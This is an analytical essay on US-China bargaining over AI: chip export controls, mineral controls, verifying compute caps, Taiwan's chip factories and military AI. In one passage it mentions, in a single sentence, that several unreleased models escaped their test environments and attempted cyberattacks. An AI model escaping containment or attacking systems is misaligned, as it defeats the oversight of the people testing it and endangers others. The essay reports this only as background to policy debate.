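American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI. According to the Chinese government, its delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement, and they did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

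Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The US kept its chip controls in force, so Beijing was willing to reach at least one understanding on AI without relief from them. But Beijing gave up very little by agreeing, since it is hard to imagine that either government wanted AI to make that decision.

Under Trump, the US government began charging for permission to sell controlled chips to China. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some AI chip sales there if 15% of the revenue went to the US Treasury. Trump had first asked for 20%, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). On December 8 he approved sales of more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, for a 25% share. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research organization that opposed the decision, noted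 in *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) that Chinese authorities would reportedly limit purchases of some approved chips. In September, China's internet regulator had again told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*.

The money came from the chipmakers, and there is no sign that Washington asked Beijing for anything on AI safety in exchange. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States was getting little in return and that fear of disrupted trade was reshaping US export controls. If this is right, Washington had already linked chips to trade.

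Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). During the visit, the Commerce Department reportedly approved chip sales to Chinese technology companies, a move one expert criticized in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. By September 19, the two sides had signed nothing on AI and the licensed chips were still not being shipped, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. A Washington Times opinion column had noted after the May summit that both governments' restrictions were blocking the sales.

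### The September agreement and the November rule

The US and China held the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September 2026, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said it took place under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. Under that arrangement, many of the officials who negotiate tariffs also discuss AI safety.

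Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, as the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted beforehand. The results listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) include plans for a regular AI dialogue and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The list also includes a reciprocal tariff reduction covering $30 billion of goods and the arrival of two pandas in Atlanta, but no limit on compute or change to chip controls.

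Xinhua listed the next AI exchange for November. The White House said "by November" and called the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary omitted both topics, and neither government explained what would count as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

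The remote-access rule came next, after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. So Bessent's department was tightening the controls while he was describing the agenda for the AI dialogue.

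Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said the restrictions "run counter to the common understandings between the two countries." *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They met for about an hour on November 19, the day the rule took effect.

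Trump told NBC after the summit that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails," but had not gone into what this meant. The financial news service BigGo Finance reported the remark in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). No official summary of the meeting appears to contain the phrase, so it is probably best treated as something Trump said in an interview. On the same day, Trump rejected global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

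Bessent was a little more definite when he spoke to CNBC the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters account reproduced in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that competition over AI would not affect this agreement, a clear statement of delinking. In the same interview he praised the new curbs on remote access and said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a license.

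It is unclear whether the AI dialogue due in November took place. The governments had not announced a date by November 17, and neither appears to have reported a meeting by early December. The incident channel's staffing was also unclear. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Do continued talks count against linkage?

China could have canceled the Shenzhen meeting or withdrawn from the AI dialogue over the rule, just as it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over US weapons sales to Taiwan. Its warm reception of Trump in November 2026 is some evidence that Beijing does not make all cooperation on AI depend on chips.

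It would be easy to make too much of this.

 

Canceling the summit would have endangered tariff cuts and a trade truce that runs out on January 10, 2027, so China had good reasons unrelated to AI to hold it. The AI talks themselves had almost no downside. Former American officials told Chow that such talks give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials presumably learn something too. A government that firmly intended to accept a compute cap only in exchange for chips would still attend.

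Russia accepted New START and balked only at the next reduction. The evidence on China doesn't extend that far, because nobody has asked it to accept even a first limit on compute. Guo's complaint about "common understandings" may also matter later, because it lets Beijing argue that Washington broke the spirit of the summits first. Russia's unilateral statement in 2010 similarly gave it an argument for withdrawing from New START, though it never withdrew.

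A better test would be a proposal that required China to give something up, such as letting foreign inspectors into its data centers. If China refused, citing the chip controls, but showed interest once the United States offered to relax them, the link would be real. If China accepted with the controls still in place, the link would be weaker than one would expect from the arithmetic.

### Throttling as a threat

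In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose using American leverage openly. They wrote after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of frontier AI, and after several unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. They argue that China will never accept an agreement to slow down that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to obtain a deal that slows both countries. Chip controls are the obvious way to throttle it.

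The first half of the argument rules out the proportional cut in the example, since ceilings of 5 and 1 would make second place a legal obligation. The second half depends on what China expects to happen if it agrees. Some invented payoffs for China show why:

| | United States does not throttle | United States throttles |
|---|---|---|
| China refuses the deal | 0 | −4 |
| China accepts the deal | −1 | −5 |

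Let r be the chance that the United States throttles China after a refusal, and q the chance that it does so even after China accepts. Refusing is worth −4r to China, and accepting is worth −1 − 4q. China should accept only if r exceeds q by more than 0.25.

A very credible threat can therefore fail. China should refuse if it puts r at 90% and q at 80%, but accept if it puts them at 50% and 10%, even though the threat is then much weaker. Washington has to convince Beijing both that it would tighten the controls after a refusal and that it would relax them after an agreement.

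The second promise is harder to believe. The United States loosened its controls in August and December 2025 and tightened them in November 2026, and none of these decisions appears to have depended on what China did about AI safety. Given this record, a Chinese official would reasonably estimate that r and q are close. The November rule leaves room for a bargain, because the government reviews applications case by case and could approve more of them without rewriting the rule. But nobody in Washington has publicly said what China would have to do to earn the approvals.

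The threat of throttling also changes what the United States wants. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls believe that America can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down too. On this view, controls could make a deal unnecessary by slowing China without one. Rhodium estimates that robust enforcement would double the compute gap in 2027, from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1. If American compute then stood still while China's tripled every year, a lead of 6 to 1 would last about 20 months and a lead of 12 to 1 about 27. The tripling is an assumption, and a lead in compute is not the same as a lead in capability, but seven extra months is a fairly modest gain for such a large effort. The United States would still need China's agreement for a longer slowdown, but if it mainly wanted to stay ahead, it might prefer throttling to the deal that throttling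 was supposed to produce.

### Mistrust and self-sufficiency

Critics argue that the controls make an agreement harder to reach, because leverage is of little use without some trust. Washington imposed the controls without offering to lift them in exchange for a pause or a cap. Beijing already accuses the United States of using national security as a pretext, and it may well see a proposed compute cap as another way to keep China behind, especially if the proposal comes from the government that wrote the November rule.

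The United States and the Soviet Union reached arms control agreements in 1972 and 1987 despite their mistrust, because each wanted something specific from the other. Inspections and satellites let governments check compliance without trusting each other, which partly answers the objection that mistrust rules out an agreement on AI compute. But while inspectors can verify how many chips China has, they can't verify that Washington will keep supplying them, and chip controls have led Chinese officials to question whether it will.

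The other objection is that controls push China to make its own chips. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been a prominent advocate of this view, and of selling to China to keep it dependent on American technology. Rhodium Group's estimates of the American lead in 2030 allow a rough check:

| China's domestic chip production | Looser American policy | Tighter American policy |
|---|---|---|
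| Grows weakly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Grows strongly | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

In the extreme case, tight controls guarantee that Chinese production grows strongly and loose controls guarantee that it does not. The American lead is 5 to 1 either way. In any less extreme case, tighter controls leave the United States further ahead in 2030. The objection therefore has to depend on what happens later, once China is self-sufficient and American export policy no longer matters to it.

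The United States could lose much of its leverage to negotiate a compute cap as China's chip production grows. Loosening the controls shrinks the American lead from 17 to 5 if Chinese production is weak, but only from 5 to 3 if it is strong. An offer to loosen them in exchange for a lower cap is therefore worth much less to China in the second case. If the United States intends to trade chip controls for a cap, it should probably do so before China's chip industry catches up.

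China's response to the H200 suggests that looser controls would not have stopped its drive for self-sufficiency. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Defenders of the controls can point out that Beijing was discouraging purchases while Washington was permitting them. Critics can reply that the 2022 controls had already made China reluctant to depend on American suppliers.

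Chinese companies were renting large amounts of compute in Malaysia, so the few orders for the H200 do not show that China has little use for compute. The companies seem to want American chips more than their government wants them to have them. An offer of more H200s might therefore win few concessions from Beijing. Beijing would value help making its own chips far more, but Washington would find that help correspondingly harder to offer.

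## Critical minerals and chip manufacturing as bargaining leverage

China can also withhold materials from the United States. It produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, and refines most of the rare earths, which go into magnets and many electronic parts. As the United States tightened its chip controls and raised tariffs in 2024 and 2025, China restricted exports of these materials. In late 2025 the two governments jointly suspended some of their newest controls. That agreement is the closest precedent so far for the kind of trade a compute cap might involve, although neither side gave up any compute.

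### From gallium to data centers

An AI chip begins with refined minerals, including silicon metal, the raw material for the wafers on which factories build chips. Machines from the Dutch company ASML print the finest circuit patterns on these wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced processors. It then packages each AI processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory so they can exchange data very quickly. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble the packaged chips into servers, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes. The servers go to data centers, which need a lot of electricity. In the United States, a typical new power plant waits about five years for a grid connection.

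Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each step is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index:

HHI = 10,000 × Σs²

Here s is each supplier's market share. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration, which is easier to picture than the index.

| Step | Largest suppliers | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
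|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 1.0 |
| Graphite processing | China, 93% | 1.2 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 1.2 |
| Chip design software | Three companies, 74% | 4.9 |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | 1.0 |
| Leading-edge processors | Taiwan, 92% | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100% | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 1.2 |
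| Cloud computing | Three companies, 63% | 7.1 |

China dominates the first steps of the chip supply chain, and the United States and its partners dominate the middle. Beijing can restrict gallium by itself, but Washington needs other governments to cooperate to use the bottlenecks in the middle as leverage, because many of the key companies there are Dutch, Taiwanese or South Korean.

Mineral controls do most of their damage by cutting off supply, not by raising prices. Akimitsu points out that when an input's price rises by 1%, the cost of the product rises by 1% times the input's share of that cost. Suppose a $30,000 piece of hardware contains $3 worth of gallium. If the price of gallium rose tenfold, the hardware would cost only $27 more, but if the maker could get no gallium at all, it could not build the hardware. (The processors themselves are silicon. Gallium goes mostly into other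 parts, such as power supplies and optical links, where manufacturers can sometimes substitute something else.)

This leverage may not last. Gallium is a trace byproduct of aluminum ores, which many countries have, so China dominates production because of its refineries, not its geology. Other countries could build refineries, just as China could build chip factories. So far they have not, and China's share of gallium production has risen since 2020.

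### Why a cap would depend on the factories

Governments could check a compute cap by looking for data centers or by tracking chips, and Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity in 2024. Most data centers do no AI work, so inspecting all of them would waste much effort. By contrast, fewer than 20 fabrication plants were needed to make AI chips.

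This difference matters more as the cap falls. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that satellites can reliably find data centers of about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. A smaller cluster can break a lower cap, and at some point inspectors can no longer expect to find every hidden cluster. Tracking new chips from the factory keeps working, because nobody can yet build a secret plant able to make frontier AI chips. Enforcing a deeper cap would therefore depend more on a few factories, and their host governments could ask for more in return for access.

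Tracking new chips does not cover those already sold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI had traced only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at fabrication. Under Article VI, any plant that inspectors cannot track would have to stop making AI chips. No party could sell AI chips or the equipment for making them unless the treaty's technical body authorized and tracked the sale. The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

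Under rules like these, a dispute about supply could easily become a dispute about compliance. Suppose the agreement lets American companies replace worn-out chips, and China then bans gallium exports. Washington would say China was taking away something the agreement allowed, while Beijing would say the ban was a trade measure and had nothing to do with AI. Or suppose the technical body approves the sale of a chipmaking machine to a Chinese plant, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, refuses to license it. Beijing would then have the same complaint. Negotiators would have to decide whether permission to make chips includes a right to the materials and machines needed to make them.

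Koopmanschap and Barten examine only whether monitoring is technically feasible, and they set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may well be harder. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities (2025)* suggests checking that a plant has shut down by watching it from satellites and measuring its electricity use. This seems quite practical, but persuading Taiwan to shut the plant down would be impractical.

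### Trading one control for another

China began requiring licenses for gallium and germanium exports in 2023. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. The same order also barred, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and required stricter checks on graphite, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

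In April 2025 China introduced controls on certain rare earths. In October it greatly expanded them and added controls on lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

Between those two steps, the United States adopted its affiliates rule. Its Entity List names foreign companies that need a license to buy American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, in total, by listed companies, so a company in which two listed companies each held 25% would be restricted automatically. This made it much harder for a listed Chinese company to buy through a subsidiary.

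Trump and Xi met in South Korea that fall and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from November 10, 2025. China paused its October controls for a year and suspended the second part of the 2024 order until November 27, 2026. It also promised general licenses to export rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The ban on sales to the American military stayed in force.

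This is good evidence that American export controls are negotiable, even though Washington justifies them on national security grounds. China's mineral controls pressured the United States into backing down.

The exchange is weaker evidence that Washington would trade the chip controls themselves. The affiliates rule had been in effect for only six weeks, and the main controls on AI chips, which date from 2022, were not part of the exchange. China's October measures were equally new. Both governments mostly gave up measures they had just imposed. A government that expects to negotiate this way has a reason to impose new controls so that it has something to give up, much as the Nixon administration kept asking Congress for missile defense sites that had no military rationale.

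In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that the United States and China would extend the truce by only two months, from November 10 to January 10, 2027. He said they were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things," according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American suspension accordingly.

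China renewed several measures at once. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists a suspended 24% tariff, the rare-earth controls, port fees on American-linked ships and restrictions on more than two dozen American companies. China also said it would adjust its tariffs if the United States imposed new ones under Section 301, a trade law Washington planned to use after courts struck down earlier tariffs.

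The American rule on remote access to chips came a week later. On November 17, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban expire as scheduled ten days later.

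On November 24 China instead extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The previous suspension had lasted a year. The two governments had already agreed in September to two-month extensions for the rest of the truce, so the shorter term is not evidence of a response to the new chip rule.

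The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing is holding back partly because Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and partly because nobody yet knows how strictly the United States will enforce the rule. The rule could matter a great deal, because the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centers abroad by the end of 2027. Zhao Minghao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but "retains a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further."

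If Zhao is right, Beijing has separated the two issues for now but can still link them again within weeks. That is more useful to Beijing than carrying out the threat or abandoning it.

### What short renewals do to a long commitment

A two-month extension is shorter than the time it takes to produce an AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* puts processor fabrication about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so a processor made on the day an extension begins would ship about seven weeks after it expires.

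Short renewal periods cause the most trouble for commitments that require a large initial sacrifice and bring benefits slowly. Suppose a state must scrap some chips, a one-time loss of 5, in return for a secure supply of minerals worth 1 every two months. If each renewal independently succeeds with probability p, the arrangement lasts 1/(1 − p) periods on average.

| Chance of each renewal | Average number of two-month periods | Net gain from scrapping the chips |
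|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3 | −1.7 |
| 80% | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | +5 |

The state should refuse unless it thinks each renewal has a better than 80% chance of happening. If the other side guaranteed the supply for a full year, the state would receive six periods of supply and gain overall even if the deal then ended. These figures are invented, but a compute cap would involve many costs of this kind, such as dismantling hardware or fitting data centers with monitoring equipment.

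Short terms do have an advantage, because when one side cheats, the other can respond within weeks by letting its own concession lapse, without a court or vote. For example, the affiliates rule's license requirements "snap back" when its suspension ends, according to Paul Weiss' *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule*. This approach works better for tariffs and licenses, which governments can restore quickly, than for a compute cap, because a state that has dismantled its chips cannot quickly replace them.

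If a commitment on AI expired on the same day as the rest of the truce, a quarrel over farm products could end both. In September Bessent said that China was meeting its promise to buy soybeans but falling short on other American farm products. Six renewals a year would also give each side six chances to add a demand. Negotiators could use mutual suspension for a cap, but they would need much longer terms and probably a separate schedule.

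### Taiwan

Taiwan makes about 92% of leading-edge processors, so any agreement to monitor chips from fabrication onward would have to begin most of that monitoring there. Taiwan has its own elected government and armed forces. Beijing claims it as part of China, while the United States sells it weapons but does not recognize it as a state.

It is therefore unclear who would let the inspectors in. If Taiwan signed the agreement as a party, Beijing would object that this treated Taiwan as a country. If Beijing signed on Taiwan's behalf, Taiwan would surely refuse to cooperate. A dispute over Taiwan can also stop talks on other subjects, as happened with nuclear arms control talks in 2024.

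International bodies have found ways to work around Taiwan's disputed status. The International Atomic Energy Agency has applied safeguards to Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades, although it treats Beijing as the only government of China. The World Trade Organization admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory." Inspectors from a technical agency might enter chip plants on similar terms, with all parties agreeing not to say what the arrangement implies about Taiwan's status. TSMC would worry more than a nuclear plant's operator about what the inspectors learned, since its manufacturing methods are very valuable and China badly wants them, so inspectors would probably have to come from countries without a competing chip industry.

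Inspectors could instead monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory, which goes almost entirely into AI chips. In leading-edge chip plants, they would see a lot of work unrelated to AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* found that the four leading AI chip designers used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and other products. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, so much of the monitoring could take place outside Taiwan. If each AI chip needed eight stacks of memory, 80 million stacks would be enough for at most 10 million chips. Counting stacks would miss chips designed to work without this memory and any memory that China made secretly.

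The United States already obtains some information from chip factories through its own rules. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule gives chip fabricators and packagers fewer ways to show that a processor from an unapproved designer is not controlled. A treaty could build on such checks, though China would be unlikely to accept monitoring run by the United States alone.

So negotiators could probably discuss how to monitor fabrication without settling Taiwan's status. Leaving Taiwan out seems harder when they consider what would happen if the agreement collapsed. In the earlier breakout example, the United States could add 4 units of compute in the following year and China only 1. But most of those 4 units would come from Taiwan, which China could blockade or attack. Suppose doing so would reduce the American figure to 1.

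| Equal ceiling | US–China ratio after a year with Taiwan's factories | Ratio without them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The lower the compute cap, the more of the American advantage after a breakout depends on Taiwan. A deep cap could therefore make control of the island's chip factories more valuable in a crisis, a disturbing side effect for an agreement meant to reduce danger. China's decision whether to go to war over Taiwan would depend far more on other considerations, and the effect will shrink as chip production grows elsewhere. TSMC has already made wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona.

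Taiwan might also dislike a deep cap. Many Taiwanese see the world's dependence on their chip plants as a "silicon shield" that gives other countries a reason to defend them. An agreement that stopped or sharply limited AI chip production would weaken that shield.

### A simulated negotiation

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate bargaining over the 2022 American chip controls. The 13 actors, based on public records, included the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers, TSMC and Taiwan. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, played the roles.

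In the first exercise, the actors tried to persuade one another over ten rounds, and almost none changed position. Companies on both sides wanted looser controls. The simulated Chinese government preferred to keep the controls because they supported its push for self-reliance, and simulated Taiwan wanted them because they kept its factories indispensable.

The researchers then let the actors propose joint projects and accept or reject them. Over six rounds, the actors formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. They split into two camps that built rival supply chains. For example, the American camp planned a factory in Arizona that would be closed to China, and the Chinese camp planned a $50 billion chip fund.

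When the researchers required each actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had members from both sides. The actors agreed to a category of weaker chips that both sides could verify and trade, joint research on older chips, and an exchange of market access for an end to retaliation. They also traded compute for safety commitments. But they did not trade the most advanced chips, which a compute cap would mainly concern.

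This should not be treated as a forecast. Le and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to the instruction they gave. The 77 coalitions came from the same few actors responding to one another, so they are far from independent tests. The benchmark checks some of its predictions against historical records, but it does not score whether coalitions like these would form. On a task it does score, predicting whether a policy helps or harms each actor, separate agents did worse than a single model that handled all the actors together (0.65 against 0.77, where 1 is perfect).

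In 2025 Washington and Beijing suspended controls in return for each other's concessions. The simulated actors did not do this unprompted, and the deal was much closer to the ones they made when a researcher instructed them to include a rival. The two governments had no such instruction, but factories were running short of rare earths.

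## Military AI and cyber capabilities that a cap might leave free

Developers need chips and minerals to train a model, but armed forces and intelligence agencies care more about how they can use it afterwards. A limit on training would restrict some of these uses far more than others. A state could therefore refuse a lower cap on the grounds that the agreement leaves out the source of the other side's advantage, as Russia argued about precision weapons.

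No government appears to have taken this position on either military AI or cyber operations. There is evidence of how the United States and China have handled the two subjects separately, but any claim about how either would affect talks on a cap is an inference.

### What a training cap would restrict

A drone needs very little compute to recognize a tank. ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network from 2015, takes about 3×10¹⁸ operations to train, which a single H100 could perform in under an hour at full rated speed. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute starts monitoring training runs at 10²² FLOP, about 3,000 times higher. Military versions may be much larger and still fall well under that level. A cap low enough to stop them would also stop a great deal of harmless software.

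A cap would only partly restrict AI for targeting and planning. Small models can pick out vehicles in satellite images, but software that processes intelligence reports or proposes plans increasingly uses large language models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships between defense contractors and leading AI companies to build such tools. A cap would deny armies larger models but leave them the ones they already have, which they may need years to use fully.

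Frontier models have had the strongest cyber capabilities. Concern rose in Washington and Beijing after Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026. Chow says the model showed an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. A training cap should therefore slow further growth in cyber capability, but it would not limit how many copies of an existing model a state runs. If one H100 could run 30 copies, a data center with 100,000 H100s could run 3 million at once, and none of that work would count as training. The state with more chips, currently the United States, would keep a large advantage in attack and defense.

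### Do these capabilities matter more as the cap falls?

Suppose a state's strength in AI is the sum of two parts. The first comes from its frontier models and, without a cap, is worth 10 to state A and 6 to state B. The second comes from drones and similar applications that a cap does not affect, and is worth 4 to A and 2 to B.

| Cap on frontier models | A | B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 8 | 1.75 |
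| 6 | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The first cap helps B a lot. Each later reduction makes A relatively stronger again, and a cap of 0.5 leaves B slightly worse off than no agreement would. B would have good reason to sign the first agreement and then refuse to go lower unless A also limited its drones, much as Russia accepted New START and then refused further reductions.

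This result assumes that governments care about relative strength. A's absolute lead is 2 at every level of the cap, so a government that looked only at that lead would have no new complaint. The example also treats drones and frontier models as interchangeable, which they are not.

Either the United States or China could be in B's position. American companies lead in frontier models and in much military software, but China makes most of the world's small commercial drones and could probably produce more military drones than the United States could match. Under a very low cap, the United States might be the one asking for limits on autonomous weapons.

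The comparison with precision weapons is also imperfect. Precision weapons worried Russia because they could destroy the warheads a treaty left it, whereas a drone that finds tanks does not affect the other side's remaining compute.

Sabotage of data centers is a closer match. Suppose a state has spread its chips evenly over 100 sites and an adversary can disable eight of them, by cyberattack or with missiles. The state keeps 92% of its compute. If an agreement reduces it to 10 equal sites, the same attack disables 80% of its remaining compute, and the attacker will know where the sites are from the declarations made under the agreement. A state that expected the agreement to collapse would worry about this. But losing data centers would be much less serious than losing a nuclear deterrent, since it would not leave the country open to destruction.

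Some strategists would want to keep the ability to sabotage. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. A government that relied on this kind of deterrence to enforce a cap would have a reason to leave its own cyber weapons out of the agreement.

### Nuclear command and the 2024 suspension

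The clearest US–Chinese commitment on military AI is Biden and Xi's statement on human control of nuclear weapons, made in Lima on November 16, 2024. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The statement defined no terms and provided for no inspections. It also did not address AI that advises the decision-maker, for instance by judging whether a radar signal is an attack. Because it concerns who decides, it allows models of any size. It therefore does little to reassure a state worried about what a compute cap leaves out.

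Four months earlier, on July 17, China's foreign ministry had said it would put off a new round of consultations on arms control and nonproliferation, blaming continued American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023. In June, Washington had approved a sale of armed drones to Taiwan worth about $360 million. Matthew Miller, the State Department's spokesman, replied that China was following Russia's lead in refusing to discuss arms control while it had other disputes with the United States.

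Linking nuclear talks to drone sales to Taiwan looks tactical, since the sales do not change what nuclear limits would do for either side. Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between the two sides, as Beijing would point out, but that is a reason to hold the talks.

Xi agreed to the statement in Lima despite the suspension, even though Washington had not stopped selling arms to Taiwan. Beijing seems to have treated a short declaration differently from regular consultations that might lead to limits or inspections. Talks on lowering a compute cap would be more like the consultations. A long suspension would also damage a compute cap more than it would a nuclear ceiling. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, then after an 18-month pause, developers under an unchanged cap could do what would have required about five times as much compute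 at the start.

### Crisis communications and the Shenzhen meeting

In September 2026 the Chinese and U.S. militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible," according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, described the Chinese statement as light on details. Disagreements inside the Trump administration were slowing the talks by mid-November, according to a South China Morning Post report summarized by the Russian magazine Profil (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a signing by early December.

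A crisis line is useful when one side's machine does something its commanders did not order, but it does not limit which machines either side may have.

Other military contacts continued despite the dispute over chips. Chinese and American officers met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The meeting began two days after the United States issued its rule on remote access to chips. In 2022, however, China canceled these same talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. These two episodes suggest, though only weakly, that China is more willing to interrupt military talks over Taiwan than over chips.

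Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen contains two different commitments. In remarks AsiaOne reported, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then spoke of major operations. A commitment on any military decision would cover a drone choosing a target, while one limited to major operations would allow a human to order an offensive and leave every later choice to machines.

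The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to always remain under human control but does not mention military operations. His next reported remark is a warning about Taiwan. Until the two governments publish a common text, Bessent's version is best treated as an American description of the meeting.

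### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Most governments want binding rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. They have been discussing such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Halfway through the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a campaign group counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument.

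The conference could act only by consensus. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). After an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections, the parties settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

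In the hypothetical bargain between A and B, limits on military AI were such a large loss for A that the whole linked package failed. US resistance in Geneva is some evidence that the United States would also see such limits as a large loss, at least if they were legally binding.

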